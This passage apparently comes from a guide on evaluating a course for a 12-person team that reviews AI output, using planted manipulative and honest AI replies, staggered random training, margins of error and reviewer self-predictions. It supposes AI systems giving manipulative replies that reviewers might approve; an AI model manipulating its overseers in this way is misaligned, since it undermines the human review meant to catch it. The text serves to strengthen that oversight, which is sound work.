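A company with 12 people reviewing AI output cannot recruit 1,000 per group, but it can collect many more judgements from each person. It could plant manipulative and honest replies in their normal work for several months and train three randomly chosen reviewers each month. In any month, it would compare the trained reviewers with those still waiting. Simply comparing results before and after training would be less reliable, because the AI system or the workload might also have changed.

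Suppose each reviewer judges 50 planted manipulative replies before the course and 50 after it, and approves about 40% of them at first. If the course's effect varies between reviewers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the estimate of its average effect has a margin of error of about 9 points. The company could detect a fall in the approval rate from 40% to 25%, but probably not a fall to 34%.

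The larger number of judgements does make individual results useful. With 50 manipulative replies, the margin of error for one reviewer's approval rate is about 14 percentage points, compared with about 43 for a person who has five conversations. Reviewers could predict at the start of a month how many planted replies they will wrongly approve, and later see how close they were. The company should ask for these predictions only in randomly chosen months, in case making one puts reviewers on guard. It should also ask trained reviewers not to discuss the course with colleagues who are still waiting to take it, although in a team of 12 some probably will.
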